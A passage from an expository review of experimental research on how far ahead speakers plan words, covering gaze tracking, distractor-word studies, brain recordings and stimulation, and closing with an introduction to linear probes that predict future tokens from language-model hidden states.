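Ganushchak and Chen expected people to look at the fly for less time if they had just heard a story that mentioned one. In the picture task, the story didn't reliably change how long people looked at the fly, although it did make them start speaking sooner. In the reading task, people looked at the word longer in total if they had heard it in the story (755 milliseconds against 680). The researchers suggest that the earlier word may have interfered with recognising the new one, or that readers were trying to connect the sentence to the story.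 Under either explanation, people spent some of the extra time on something other than preparing to say "fly".

### What gaze cannot show

Some words in a sentence don't correspond to a single place in the picture. A speaker can look at a tailor or a dress, but not at "is" or "the", and "cutting" involves both the tailor and the dress. Konopka (2018) asked people questions that made different parts of an event relevant to the answer, and found that they looked at both characters while preparing the verb. A look at the tailor could therefore help a speaker prepare either "tailor" or "cutting", and we can't tell which from the look alone.

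Speakers also notice things they hardly look at. In Konopka's pictures with two dresses, speakers very rarely looked at the other dress in the first 600 milliseconds, yet its presence already changed how much they looked at the tailor, so they must have noticed it out of the corner of their eye. An experimenter who counted only what speakers looked at directly would have missed why they needed to say "long".

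In *Verb bias and verb-specific competition effects on sentence production*, people watched a video of one person giving something to another and began describing it when only a green circle was left on the screen. They looked much less at the side where the recipient had been, although they still had to mention the recipient. With some verbs, those who went on to name the recipient first looked back towards that side while saying "Kate gave the". Gaze can therefore reflect planning even when there is nothing to see, but speakers who keep looking at the circle may be planning the same words from memory.

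People don't always mention what they look at, either. *Sources of variation in developmental language disorders* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds and adults watched short films, such as one of a boy skating into a net. At first the children looked at the skates and the net about as much as the adults did, but they were less likely to mention both, saying for example "the boy went into the net" or "the boy skated". Their early looks would therefore have overstated how much they were going to say.

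Slips of the tongue provide the clearest evidence that gaze doesn't show which word a speaker will say. *The Eyes Are Right When the Mouth Is Wrong* examined errors that speakers corrected themselves, such as starting to say "hammer" for an axe. Speakers' looks at the axe were very similar before the wrong name and before the right one. If the errors came from rushing or not looking properly, the looks should have been shorter before the wrong name. An experimenter could have predicted from the eye movements alone that a speaker was about to name the axe, but not that she would call it a hammer.

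## Priming and interference: disturbing a word before it is spoken

Unlike eye movements, the picture-word task can test whether a speaker is preparing a particular word. While she gets ready to describe a picture, the experimenter plays or displays a word, called a distractor, that she has been asked to ignore. If the distractor is related to a word she is preparing, she may start speaking later or sooner than she would after an unrelated one.

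Suppose a Dutch speaker sees an arrow beside a bag and has to say "de pijl en de tas" ("the arrow and the bag"). At about the moment the picture appears, she hears a word through headphones, such as "koffer" (suitcase), which is close to "tas" in meaning, or "tand" (tooth), which begins with the same sounds. The experimenter measures how long she takes to start saying "de pijl" and compares that with how long she takes after hearing an unrelated word. Psychologists call a later start interference and an earlier one facilitation, or priming.

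A distractor with a similar meaning usually slows the speaker down, which is called interference. According to a model by Roelofs, "suitcase" and "bag" activate each other through the concepts they share, but the distractor "suitcase" gains more activation than "bag", so the speaker takes longer to select "bag". A distractor with a similar sound usually speeds the speaker up, which is called facilitation. For example, hearing the Dutch word "tand" ("tooth") activates sounds that the speaker also needs for "tas" ("bag"). Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990) used distractors to study these two stages, selecting a word and retrieving its sounds, in *Exploring the Time Course of Lexical Access in Language Production*.

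The same logic applies to a word later in the utterance. If the speaker starts talking before she has chosen "tas", neither distractor should affect when she starts. If she has chosen it but has not yet retrieved its sounds, "koffer" should delay her and "tand" should make no difference.

### Two nouns and two kinds of distractor

Meyer (1996), in *Lexical Access in Phrase and Sentence Production*, ran this test in four experiments with 200 Dutch students. Half the experiments used phrases like "the arrow and the bag" and the other half used sentences like "the arrow is next to the bag". The average effects of a related distractor, compared with an unrelated one, were as follows:

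| Distractor and utterance | Related to the first noun | Related to the second noun |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, phrases | 23 ms later | 23 ms later |
| Meaning, sentences | 38 ms later | 26 ms later |
| Sound, phrases | 43 ms sooner | 7 ms later (not reliable) |
| Sound, sentences | 37 ms sooner | 12 ms later (not reliable) |

Distractors related in meaning delayed speech when they resembled either noun, but distractors related in sound sped it up only when they resembled the first. Meyer concluded that before speakers started talking, they had selected the lemmas of both nouns but the sound form of only the first. This agrees with evidence from speech errors that people plan words further ahead than sounds.

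Differences between the distractor words can't easily explain the pattern, because Meyer used the same words in the related and unrelated conditions, paired with different pictures. In the sound experiments she also swapped the positions of the two objects for half the speakers, and the results were similar. In phrases, a sound-related distractor helped with the first noun if it began up to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but not when it began at 450 milliseconds, presumably because speakers had already retrieved the sounds by then. A distractor for the second noun might have needed to come later, but it didn't help at any of the times Meyer tried.

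The meaning result could also arise because hearing "suitcase" slows the speaker's understanding of the picture rather than her choice of the word "bag". Schriefers and colleagues found evidence against this, since the interference disappeared when people only had to recognise pictures, but Meyer points out that recognising a picture may draw on different information from naming it. She therefore allows that speakers may have processed the concepts of both objects and the sounds of the first noun. If so, the experiments do not show how many lemmas they had selected.

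In an earlier picture-word experiment, Zhao and Yang used sentences like "The chair and the boat are both red" and found interference only from distractors related to the first noun. So the wide planning scope for words is in some doubt, as is the narrow one for sounds.

### How far ahead speakers plan the sounds

Other researchers have found effects of sound well beyond the first word. Schnur, Costa and Caramazza (2006), in *Planning at the phonological level during sentence production*, asked people to say sentences like "The orange girl walks" and found that they started sooner when the distractor sounded like the verb. Damian and Dumay (2007), in *Time pressure and phonological advance planning in spoken production*, had people name coloured pictures with an article, an adjective and a noun. A distractor that sounded like the noun made them start sooner, and a deadline made them faster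 without changing the relative size of the effect. In the spoken sums, by contrast, a deadline changed how much people worked out before starting. The results may differ because a short phrase leaves little to postpone.

Damian and Dumay also used no distractors in *Effects of Phoneme Repetition in Spoken Utterance Generation* (2007). Speakers started naming a coloured object sooner when the colour and object names shared a sound, as in "green goat", than when they did not, even if the shared sound came in the middle of the words ("black pan") or at the end ("black monk"). This suggests that speakers had prepared the sounds of the noun before they said the adjective.

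Schnur (2011), in *Phonological planning during sentence production*, tested whether speakers plan the sound of a sentence's object before they start speaking. When people said sentences like "He opens the gate", a distractor that sounded like the verb made them start 24 milliseconds sooner (782 ms against 806), and one that sounded like the object made them start 12 milliseconds sooner (733 ms against 745). The object effect was reliable across speakers but not across pictures. After Schnur removed a few pictures that earlier participants had named inconsistently or found unnatural, the effect rose to 17 milliseconds and was reliable across both. The removal was justified, but the evidence is weaker because the effect's reliability across pictures depends on it.

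In an experiment without distractors, Schnur also found that speakers started sentences 21 milliseconds later if the object had a less common name, such as "gate" instead of "door". The delay was almost the same, 20 milliseconds, when they named the object alone. Speakers had therefore probably begun to retrieve the final noun before saying "He", but word frequency may affect the choice of the word as well as the retrieval of its sounds.

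### Why the studies disagree

Schnur proposes that speakers plan sounds one phonological phrase at a time. A phonological phrase is a group of phonological words that ends where a major grammatical phrase ends. "He opens the gate" is a single phonological phrase because "he" is too short and unstressed to form its own. "The arrow is next to the bag" contains two, with "the bag" in the second. Schnur's proposal would explain why Meyer found no facilitation for "bag".

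Experiments by Smith and Wheeldon (2004) support this idea. Instead of adding a distractor, they used objects with related names. Speakers started sooner when two names sounded similar, but only if both were in the same phrase, as in "The flag and the bag move up". Names with similar meanings interfered with each other whether or not they shared a phrase.

But this explanation doesn't cover all of Meyer's results. If "the flag and the bag" is one phonological phrase, then "the arrow and the bag" should be one too, and Meyer found no facilitation for the second noun there either. The result for "The orange girl walks" doesn't fit either, because it suggests that people plan beyond one phrase. By Schnur's own analysis, the verb belongs to a second phrase. She takes this to mean that the number of phrases people plan is flexible.

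Some of the disagreement may also be explained by easy first words, which can leave speakers time to plan further ahead. In several studies that found wide planning, the first word was one of only three or four colours or characters. Schnur argues that this can't explain her results, because both the verb and the object changed from trial to trial. However, each of the 16 verbs in her experiment on object names came with only two objects, and speakers had practised with all the pictures. A speaker who recognised the action as opening therefore had only "door" and "gate" to choose from.

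Repetition is harder to interpret because researchers have used it to explain opposite results. Schnur suggests that Meyer's speakers could start speaking with less prepared because they said "the A and the B" on every trial, and the familiar words in the middle gave them time to retrieve the second noun. Zhao and Yang expect speakers to plan further ahead when structures and words are repeated. Meyer's speakers studied the objects' names in a booklet and then saw each pair five times. They started about 50 milliseconds sooner in the second round than in the first, but the distractor effects didn't change systematically between rounds, so gradual learning during the session is an unlikely explanation. We can't tell from this what the speakers would have done without the booklet, or if they hadn't known that the arrow always came with the bag.

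The language may also matter. Dumay, Damian and colleagues (2009), in *Is the scope of phonological planning constrained by the syntactical role of the utterance constituents?*, found that a repeated sound helped English speakers with phrases like "green gun". In Spanish and French, where the colour comes after the noun, the repetition didn't help, and in a later Spanish experiment with more noticeable colours it slowed speakers down. Roeser, Torrance and Baguley (2025), in *Semantic contrast ahead*, report that whether speakers plan beyond the first noun of a phrase is partly determined by how the words in the phrase depend on one another.

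The evidence about verbs is also inconsistent. An early effect of the verb's sound implies that the speaker has already selected its lemma. But Momma (2016) describes five experiments by Schriefers and colleagues in which German speakers completed sentences with the verb either first or last while ignoring distractor words, such as "cry" when the verb was "laugh". The experiments provided no evidence that speakers select a later verb before they start speaking.

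### The nearest thing to an intervention

Playing a distractor word, unlike comparing opening phrases or tracking gaze, lets researchers disturb one upcoming word without changing the picture or the sentence. If hearing "suitcase" delays a speaker's start on "the arrow" more than hearing an unrelated word does, something about the bag, which she names later, was affecting her before she began to speak.

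In Meyer's two experiments on meaning, speakers started the sentences 59 milliseconds sooner than the phrases (804 ms versus 863 ms), although the sentences were longer. The distractors affected both nouns in both kinds of utterance, so the earlier start does not seem to mean that speakers had prepared less of the sentences, as the latency alone might suggest. Meyer attributes the difference to the time needed to build the structure.

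A distractor is still a crude intervention. The experimenter can't measure how much "suitcase" changes the activation of "bag", or confine the change to that word. She also can't remove "bag" from the speaker's plan, whereas a researcher can try to remove a representation from a language model by changing its hidden states. The speaker still says "the arrow and the bag", so the distractor changes only the timing of the utterance.

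The term "facilitation" describes the effect of a sound-related distractor relative to that of an unrelated one. On some trials, Meyer played a burst of noise instead of a distractor word, and speakers usually started soonest on those. Sound-related distractors therefore tend to delay speech, but less than unrelated ones do.

### When opposite effects cancel out

A distractor that people associate with an object can speed up naming, while one from the same category slows it down. A distractor related in both ways might therefore have no overall effect. To avoid this, Meyer asked one group to write down the first word that came to mind for each object's name, and another group to do the same for each distractor. She then replaced the distractors in the two most strongly associated pairs.

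Meyer couldn't remove the conflict between sounds in the same way, because it may come from the order of the words. She suggests that speakers have to retrieve the sounds of the first noun before those of the second. If the second noun is already somewhat active, a similar-sounding distractor will strengthen it at the wrong time, and the sounds of the two nouns will compete. That could explain the delays of 7 and 12 milliseconds in her experiments. It would also mean that the sounds of "bag" were active, though not selected, before speakers said "the arrow".

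Schnur describes a similar reversal in German. A distractor that sounded like "Hund" (dog) made people start sooner when they said "Hund" or "der Hund", but later when they said "der große rote Hund" ("the big red dog"). If an effect changes from speeding speech up to slowing it down as the word moves further away, it may disappear at some distance in between, even though the word is active.

The two effects could also cancel across trials. Suppose that speakers wait for the second noun's sounds on 30% of trials, and that a similar-sounding distractor saves them 35 milliseconds when they do. On the other 70% they don't wait, and competition costs them 15 milliseconds. The average effect is

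$$0.3 \times (-35) + 0.7 \times 15 = 0\ \text{ms}$$

On every trial, the second noun had an influence before speech began, but an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that it had none.

Researchers don't always agree on how to count a reversed effect. Oppermann and colleagues (2010) had German speakers remember sentences such as "Die Maus frisst den Käse" ("The mouse eats the cheese") and say them on cue. Schnur cites this study as finding no effect of sound for the word "Käse". Michel Lange and Laganaro (2014), in *Inter-subject variability modulates phonological advance planning in the production of adjective-noun phrases*, cite it as finding interference for the final noun in some types of sentence and count it as evidence for wide planning.

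### Speakers who plan differently

Michel Lange and Laganaro suspected that people also differed in ways the averages did not show. In their first experiment, 30 French speakers named pictures with phrases such as "grand chat" (big cat), and distractors that sounded like the second word had no overall effect. But the effect seemed to vary with how long speakers took to start, so in a second experiment they compared 19 slow speakers, who took 795 milliseconds on average, with 19 fast ones, who took 556.

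A distractor that sounded like the noun made the slow speakers start 30 milliseconds sooner (790 ms against 820) and had no reliable effect on the fast ones. Distractors that sounded like the adjective affected both groups about equally, which makes it less likely that the groups differed on the noun simply because any distractor has more time to act on a slow speaker. Wagner and colleagues (2010) found a similar difference with distractors related in meaning. In sentences such as "The frog is next to the mug", distractors related to the second noun interfered much less with fast speakers than with slow ones.

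There are reasons for caution about the French result. Distractors that sounded like the adjective made people start sooner in the first experiment but 30 milliseconds later in the second, although the phrases were similar. If the direction of the effect can change for the first word, which everyone has to prepare, it is risky to read much into the direction of an effect on the second word. The second experiment also used only four adjectives and twelve nouns, so speakers may have prepared them differently than they would in conversation. *An investigation of the role of working memory capacity and naming speed* found no overall effect on phrases like "the small red monkey" in either fast or slow speakers, although individuals varied widely.

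### Active before speech, but to what end?

An effect on speech onset is good evidence that the later word, or at least its concept, was active before the speaker began, but weaker evidence that she had already selected the word. Meyer's explanation for sounds could also apply to meanings, since "suitcase" might make "bag" more active, and so a stronger competitor for "arrow", even if the speaker had not yet selected "bag".

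An effect on speech onset also doesn't show that the speaker chose earlier words to suit the later one. Meyer's speakers would have said "de pijl en" whatever the second object was. Only the article just before the second noun depended on that noun, since "tas" takes "de" and "anker" (anchor) takes "het". Speech onset doesn't show when they chose that article. To find backward planning, a researcher has to look for a change in an earlier word, as in tests of whether "elephant" leads to "an" instead of "a".

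French has something similar in the liaison, a consonant that speakers pronounce at the end of certain words when the next word begins with a vowel. "Grand" normally ends in a nasal vowel, but before "ami" (friend) it gains a "t". Michel Lange and Laganaro took correct liaisons as a sign that speakers plan beyond the first word, and separately analysed 20 people who left out the consonant at least twice. Those speakers showed no effect of distractors related to the noun, as one would expect if they planned word by word. But the fast speakers in the main group, who pronounced nearly all the liaisons, showed no such effect either. By the end of the adjective they must have known how the noun began, but they could have worked that out after they started to speak.

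## Brain recordings: when an upcoming word becomes detectable

Onset times, gaze and distractors reveal preparation through the speaker's behavior. Brain recordings also cover periods with no visible behavior, and researchers can check whether a later word leaves the same traces in them as the first word does.

### What the recordings pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields just outside the head. Both signals come from large groups of neurons that are active together. The two methods track this activity millisecond by millisecond, but show only roughly where in the brain it occurs. Electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, is much more precise. However, researchers can use it only with patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, and can record only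 where surgeons have placed them.

The brain's response to one picture is usually too weak to detect in a single EEG trial. Researchers therefore repeat the trial many times, line up the recordings at the moment the picture appears, and average them. Activity unrelated to the picture tends to cancel out, and what remains is called an event-related potential (ERP).

Speaking spoils these recordings because the muscles of the face, jaw and tongue also produce electrical signals. *The use of electroencephalography (EEG) in language production research* (Ganushchak, Christoffels and Schiller, 2011) explains that researchers long avoided this problem by asking people to name pictures silently or after a delay, or to listen for a particular sound in the name. But silent naming may involve different processes from speaking aloud.

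Some researchers try to remove the muscle signals afterwards. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic processing during continuous speech production*, recorded EEG while people read sentences aloud, split the signal into statistically independent components, and kept those that an automatic classifier rated as more than 70% likely to come from the brain. Others analyse only the time before speech, which is safer but misses any planning done while speaking. A speaker who plans word by word, for example, prepares the second word while saying the first.

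### The time course for one word

*The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components* (Indefrey and Levelt, 2004) gives the standard timetable for naming one picture. Indefrey and Levelt reviewed 82 brain-imaging experiments to find where in the brain each stage takes place, and estimated the duration of each stage from reaction times and electrical recordings. Indefrey revised two of the durations in 2011. The third column below adds up the 2004 durations.

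| Stage | Duration, 2004 | Finished by | Duration, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the object and choosing a concept | 175 ms | 175 ms | 200 ms |
| Retrieving the lemma | 75 ms | 250 ms | 75 ms |
| Retrieving the sounds | 80 ms | 330 ms | 80 ms |
| Grouping the sounds into syllables | 125 ms | 455 ms | 100 ms |
| Preparing the movements | 145 ms | 600 ms | 145 ms |

Indefrey and Levelt estimated these figures from separate experiments. In one, people decided whether a picture showed something animate, and the brain responses to the two kinds of picture began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. Other evidence was consistent with times of up to 200 milliseconds, so they chose 175.

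The lemma estimate relies partly on an experiment in which German speakers had to respond to some pictures and hold back on others. Whether they should respond depended on either the object's weight or the grammatical gender of its name, which belongs to the lemma. A brain response linked to holding back peaked at 477 milliseconds when the decision depended on weight and at 550 milliseconds when it depended on gender. The 73-millisecond difference is an upper limit for retrieving the lemma, provided that gender becomes available no earlier than the lemma. Computer models of naming gave estimates of 100 to 150 milliseconds. Indefrey and Levelt therefore allowed a range of 0 to 150 milliseconds and used the midpoint, 75.

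Similar recordings indicated that the first sound of a word becomes available about 40 milliseconds after its gender. For syllables, they assumed 25 milliseconds per sound and a word of five sounds. They had no independent measurement of the last stage, so they subtracted the others from the total:

$$600 - (175 + 75 + 80 + 125) = 145\ \text{ms}$$

Any error in an earlier stage therefore carries over to the last one. The total is also approximate because it comes from three experiments in which people named the same pictures repeatedly, with average naming times between 567 and 680 milliseconds. Indefrey and Levelt warned against reading the figures too rigidly.

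In *The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components: a critical update* (2011), Indefrey concluded that newer studies had largely confirmed the timetable. But another review, *Riding the Lexical Speedway*, argued that the data behind the 2004 estimates could not give a reliable time frame for choosing a word, although other evidence showed that the brain starts looking for one within 200 milliseconds.

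In *The time course of word retrieval revealed by event-related brain potentials*, Costa, Strijkers and colleagues had people name a series of pictures, several of them from the same category. People name each further member of a category more slowly, and brain responses correlated with this slowing from 200 to 380 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The start agrees well with Indefrey and Levelt's timetable, but the effect lasts more than twice as long as the 75 milliseconds they allow for selecting the lemma. Choosing a word may take longer than they estimated, or it may happen at different times on different trials, which would make the effect look longer when the trials are averaged.

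### Do the stages overlap?

The timetable assumes that each stage ends before the next begins. Strijkers and Costa questioned this sequence in *The cortical dynamics of speaking* (2016), and some MEG results seem to contradict it. Miozzo, Pulvermüller and Hauk found in *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming* (2015) that properties of a word's meaning and of its sound affected brain activity at almost the same time. The effects peaked at 150 and 141 milliseconds, according to Roelofs and Shitova in *Importance of response time in assessing the cerebral dynamics* (2016).

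Roelofs and Shitova doubt that the speakers had retrieved the sounds by then. The speakers started talking after 722 milliseconds on average, which would leave 581 milliseconds for steps that should take 150 to 200. The sounds may have been active but not yet selected, or the measure of sound may have reflected something else, such as how familiar the objects were.

They also reanalysed a review by Munding and colleagues, who had pooled MEG studies and found that activity from different stages overlapped. In the seven picture-naming studies that Roelofs and Shitova used, average naming times ranged from 537 to 998 milliseconds. If every stage stretches in proportion, people who take 879 milliseconds to name a picture need

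$$\frac{879}{600} \times 200 = 293\ \text{ms}$$

just to recognise the object and choose a concept. By then, people who take 537 milliseconds would already be retrieving sounds. Pooling the two groups makes the stages appear to overlap even if they never do so in any one speaker. This shows that strictly separate stages are compatible with the pooled data, but the data would look much the same if the stages really did overlap.

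It is better to time meaning and sound in the same people. Carota, Schoffelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Course of Language Production as Revealed by Pattern Classification*, recorded MEG while 34 Dutch speakers named 134 pictures, and trained classifiers to recognise properties of the object or its name from the recordings. The results were as follows:

| Property | First detected after | Accuracy | Chance |
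|---|---|---|---|
| Category (animal, food, tool or clothing) | 150–250 ms | 37% | 25% |
| Short or long name | 250–350 ms | 56% | 50% |
| Number of similar-sounding words (four groups) | 350–450 ms | 28% | 25% |

Carota and colleagues took this as evidence that the stages start one after another. They had controlled for the contrast, complexity and colourfulness of the pictures, so simple visual differences probably don't explain the category result. The third result is weaker because it didn't pass the threshold that corrects for testing many sensors and moments. Word length was also detectable at 150 to 250 milliseconds over the centre of the head. The researchers attributed this to the short words being more common, a difference they had been unable to avoid.

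The order of these results fits the 2011 timetable better than their timing does. These speakers took about 850 milliseconds to name a picture. If we stretch the timetable in proportion, they should have started to retrieve the word's sounds at around 390 milliseconds, which is later than the window in which word length became detectable. Each classifier also used 150 milliseconds of recording, so the onset times are imprecise.

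These studies cover only single words, whether or not the stages overlap. They are useful for measuring planning scope because they suggest when to look for signs of a planned word in a brain recording. If a speaker chooses two nouns before she starts talking, the second should leave a trace similar to the first noun's, probably within a few hundred milliseconds after the picture appears.

### Looking for the second noun

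Zhao and Yang looked for such a trace in *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*. They used the semantic blocking effect instead of distractors. People name pictures more slowly when a block's pictures all belong to one category, such as animals, than when the categories are mixed. As with distractors, the usual explanation is that related words make selection harder.

In each of two experiments, 24 native speakers of Chinese saw one picture above another and produced sentences like "The chair and the boat are both red" or "The chair above the boat is red", using the same sentence form throughout a block. In the first experiment, the first nouns in a block came either from one category or from several, while the second nouns were always mixed. The second experiment reversed this. If speakers choose both nouns before they start speaking, they should be slower in the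 single-category blocks of both experiments.

When the first nouns shared a category, speakers started later, and their ERPs differed from those in mixed blocks between 250 and 350 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. Neither onset times nor ERPs changed when the second nouns shared a category. A second session with different categories gave the same result. Zhao and Yang concluded that speakers had chosen only the first noun before they began to speak, and that they plan their words one at a time.

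If anything, the constant repetition should have widened the planning scope. Zhao and Yang also suggest that display time may explain why Meyer found evidence that speakers had chosen both nouns. Her pictures disappeared after 800 milliseconds, often before the speaker had begun, which may have encouraged people to retrieve both names while they could still see the objects. Zhao and Yang left theirs on the screen for four seconds.

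Speakers also took longer to start "The chair and the boat" than "The chair above the boat", although there was no sign that they had chosen "boat" in either case. Zhao and Yang think the difference comes from building the sentence or from the way the pictures looked.

However, a missing effect is weaker evidence than a positive one. Zhao and Yang divided the first 600 milliseconds into twelve windows, and even the first noun produced a significant ERP effect in only two of them, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect of the second noun. They also found no effect between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, but by then many speakers had started talking, and few usable trials remained.

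It is also uncertain what the ERP effect reflects. Some researchers link it to recognising the picture rather than choosing its name. Zhao and Yang reply that, if so, the speakers would not even have recognised the second picture before they spoke. That would still be evidence against early word choice, but the ERP result would then measure how people take in the scene.

### Reading a word from brain activity

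An ERP experiment compares average responses under two conditions. In decoding, the researcher instead trains a classifier or a regression on part of the data to predict which word the person is about to produce, then tests it on the rest. If it succeeds using data from before the word appears, the recording already contained some information about the word.

Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, avoided speech movements by having people type. A typist's hands are far from the sensors, and experimenters can limit feedback by keeping the typed letters off the screen. The 35 skilled typists read and memorised a sentence, waited briefly and then typed it while the researchers recorded MEG or EEG.

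The researchers represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers, with similar vectors for words that people use in similar contexts. They then trained a linear decoder to predict the vector from the MEG signal at one moment, and measured how well its predictions correlated with the true vectors in data not used for training. Repeating this for many moments shows when a word becomes detectable and when it fades. They used a similar method for letters, syllables and the context of each word, representing the context with vectors from the language model GPT-2.

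Words were detectable from about 1.5 seconds before the person typed them. Typing a word took 799 milliseconds on average, so the lead was

$$\frac{1{,}500\ \text{ms}}{799\ \text{ms per word}} \approx 1.9\ \text{words}$$

The first syllable of a word was detectable up to 520 milliseconds before the word began, and the first letter from 220 milliseconds before. Information about context generally rose first, followed by words, syllables and letters, as we would expect if people work from the message down to individual movements. Up to five successive letters were detectable at once.

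The best correlation was 0.17 for words, or about 3% of the variance in the vectors, and 0.10 for syllables. Accuracy for the first letter peaked at 8.1 percentage points above chance with MEG and only 1.6 with EEG. Such scores can show that some information about a word is present on average, but they are far too low to identify each word reliably.

The typists had also memorised the sentence. They didn't have to decide what to write, so we can't infer from the 1.5 seconds how far ahead someone chooses words when composing a sentence. Like the eye-voice span, this lead mainly measures how early people prepare known words for output.

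Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a decoder trained at one moment worked at others. Words were detectable for about 2.8 seconds, but a decoder trained at the start of a word worked for only about 360 milliseconds. The information stayed in the brain while the pattern of activity that carried it kept changing. The researchers suggest that this change prevents successive words from interfering with one another. Because the pattern changes, a decoder trained while someone is producing a word may miss the same word earlier.

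### When a later word is an echo of an earlier one

Finding information about a later word in brain activity doesn't necessarily mean the speaker has started to prepare it, because neighbouring words predict one another. After "The tailor is cutting the", "dress" is more likely than "frog". Even if brain activity at "cutting" reflected only that word, a decoder could use it to guess the upcoming noun better than chance.

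To put this more exactly, let $x_i$ be the vector for the current word and $x_{i+1}$ the vector for the next. We can split the next word's vector into a part that follows from the current word and a remainder:

$$x_{i+1} = Cx_i + e_{i+1}$$

The matrix $C$ captures how words usually follow each other. If the brain represents only $x_i$, a decoder can still learn to output $Cx_i$, which will correlate with $x_{i+1}$. Testing on new sentences doesn't remove this correlation, because words follow each other in much the same way there. Only predicting $e_{i+1}$, the part of $x_{i+1}$ that can't be predicted from the current word, would suggest that the brain contains something more about the next word.

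Probes of language models work the same way, but use hidden states instead of sensor readings. They have the same weakness, which the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 illustrates.

Zhang and colleagues found that context was detectable earlier than the word itself, but this order could arise simply because a GPT-2 vector for a word depends on all the words before it. A decoder could therefore predict part of the vector from brain activity about what the person has already typed. The individual word vectors don't include earlier words, but they can still correlate with them, so some of the 1.5-second lead could also come from brain activity about earlier words.

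One control is to predict the later word from the earlier words alone, and count only the improvement from adding the brain recording. Another is to use sentences in which the earlier words barely help predict the later ones. Researchers can also train the decoder on isolated words, so that it cannot learn which words tend to follow which.

Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025) took this last approach in *Decoding words during sentence production*. They trained classifiers on ECoG recordings from ten patients who named six cartoon characters one at a time (a chicken, a dog, Dracula, Frankenstein, a ninja and a nurse). They then applied the classifiers to the same patients' brain activity as they described scenes with two of the characters. The few names alternated as subject and object, so knowing one name gave little help in guessing the other.

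The patients heard or read a question that encouraged them to answer with either an active sentence, such as "Dracula is hitting Frankenstein", or a passive one, such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula". In active sentences, the classifiers generally detected each character while the patient was saying its name. In passive sentences, they detected both characters throughout, so "Dracula" was already detectable while the patient was saying "Frankenstein", five words before saying "Dracula".

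This is probably not an echo of the sentence's earlier words. The presence of both characters in the picture can't be enough to explain it either, because both were also present for active sentences. But detecting a character doesn't show that the patient was preparing to say its name. The subject of a passive sentence remained detectable after the patient had said it, when it no longer needed preparing. Patients may have been keeping track of who did what to whom, which is harder when the order of the nouns is reversed.

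The location of the activity partly supports this reading. Activity in the sensorimotor cortex, which controls speech movements, followed the order of the spoken words in both kinds of sentence. The early and lingering signals in passives came mostly from two areas further forward, one favouring subjects and the other objects. Morgan and colleagues suggest that these areas represent a word's position in the sentence structure.

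The results for active sentences don't prove word-by-word planning either. The researchers trained classifiers on many short windows, from 750 milliseconds before the onset of a name to 250 milliseconds after it, which improved their chance of detecting a word in an early form. But a word planned for later in a sentence may produce a pattern that doesn't occur when someone names a single picture, and these classifiers would then miss it.

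### Stimulating the brain before a word

Decoding can't show whether a speaker uses the decoded information. To test that, researchers have to disturb the brain and see what happens to speech. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head delivers magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt activity in a small area underneath.

Jodzio, Piai and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production*, used TMS to test the timetable for naming a picture. They recruited 24 Dutch speakers and stimulated three areas on the left side of the brain, one at a time. Two of these areas are towards the back of the temporal lobe and are thought to help retrieve sounds. The third is in the frontal lobe and is thought to help form syllables. On each stimulated trial, participants received three pulses within 50 milliseconds, starting 225, 300,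 375, 450 or 525 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

Without stimulation, people took about 550 milliseconds to start saying one-syllable names. Pulses starting at 450 milliseconds delayed speech by 29 milliseconds at the frontal site and 27 milliseconds at one of the temporal sites. At the other temporal site, pulses starting at 375 milliseconds delayed it by 20 milliseconds. The researchers had expected the temporal areas to be sensitive earlier, when speakers should be retrieving the sounds. For two-syllable names, early pulses to one of the temporal areas made people start about 18 milliseconds sooner.

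Some of this may come from differences in speed between people, since a pulse at a fixed time catches a fast speaker at a later stage than a slow one. In 42% of the trials with one-syllable names and the latest pulses, people had already started speaking. Jodzio and colleagues left those pulses out of the main analysis. They also did a second analysis, which measured the time of each pulse backwards from when that person normally began to name that picture. *Response-Locked Brain Dynamics of Word Production* (Riès, Janssen and colleagues, 2013) had argued for timing brain activity both from the appearance of the picture and backwards from the start of speech. In the second analysis, pulses at all three sites slowed people down most consistently in the last 150 milliseconds or so before speech.

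That similarity is a problem for the causal test. TMS makes a clicking noise and can make muscles twitch, so it may affect people without disrupting its target stage. Participants found stimulation of the frontal site the most uncomfortable, and their discomfort ratings helped predict how long they took to speak. The experiment gives some evidence that the three areas contribute to naming, but it can't separate the stages cleanly.

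It also doesn't measure planning scope word by word, because people named only one picture at a time. Measuring that scope would require stimulating someone who is about to say "the arrow and the bag". A late start wouldn't show whether she had planned both nouns, because the pulses could have disturbed either one. But if she said "the arrow" on time and then stumbled over "bag", that would suggest she was already preparing "bag" when the pulses arrived.

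## Probes and future-token decoding: reading later words from hidden states

Decoders of brain activity work with weak signals that capture only a small part of that activity. With an open language model, a researcher can record every hidden state exactly and rerun the same text as often as needed. If the model has prepared a later word, its hidden states must contain information about that word, but they may also contain that information for other reasons.

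### Training and testing a probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe. It takes the hidden state from layer $\ell$ at position $i$ and estimates which token will appear $k$ places later:

$$p(x_{i+k}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{\ell,i} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is a sum of the numbers in the hidden state, weighted by the token's row. The vector $b$ adds a constant to each score, which lets the probe favour common tokens. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A probe this simple can do little computation, so if it succeeds, the information was probably in the hidden state in a fairly direct form.

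To train a probe, researchers let the model generate text and save its hidden states together with the tokens that followed. If the model writes "Bees are stinging a man", with one token per word, then for $k = 3$ the hidden state at "are" is paired with the token "man". Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(x_{i+k})$, which is large when the probe gives the actual token a low probability. Each combination of layer and distance needs its own probe.

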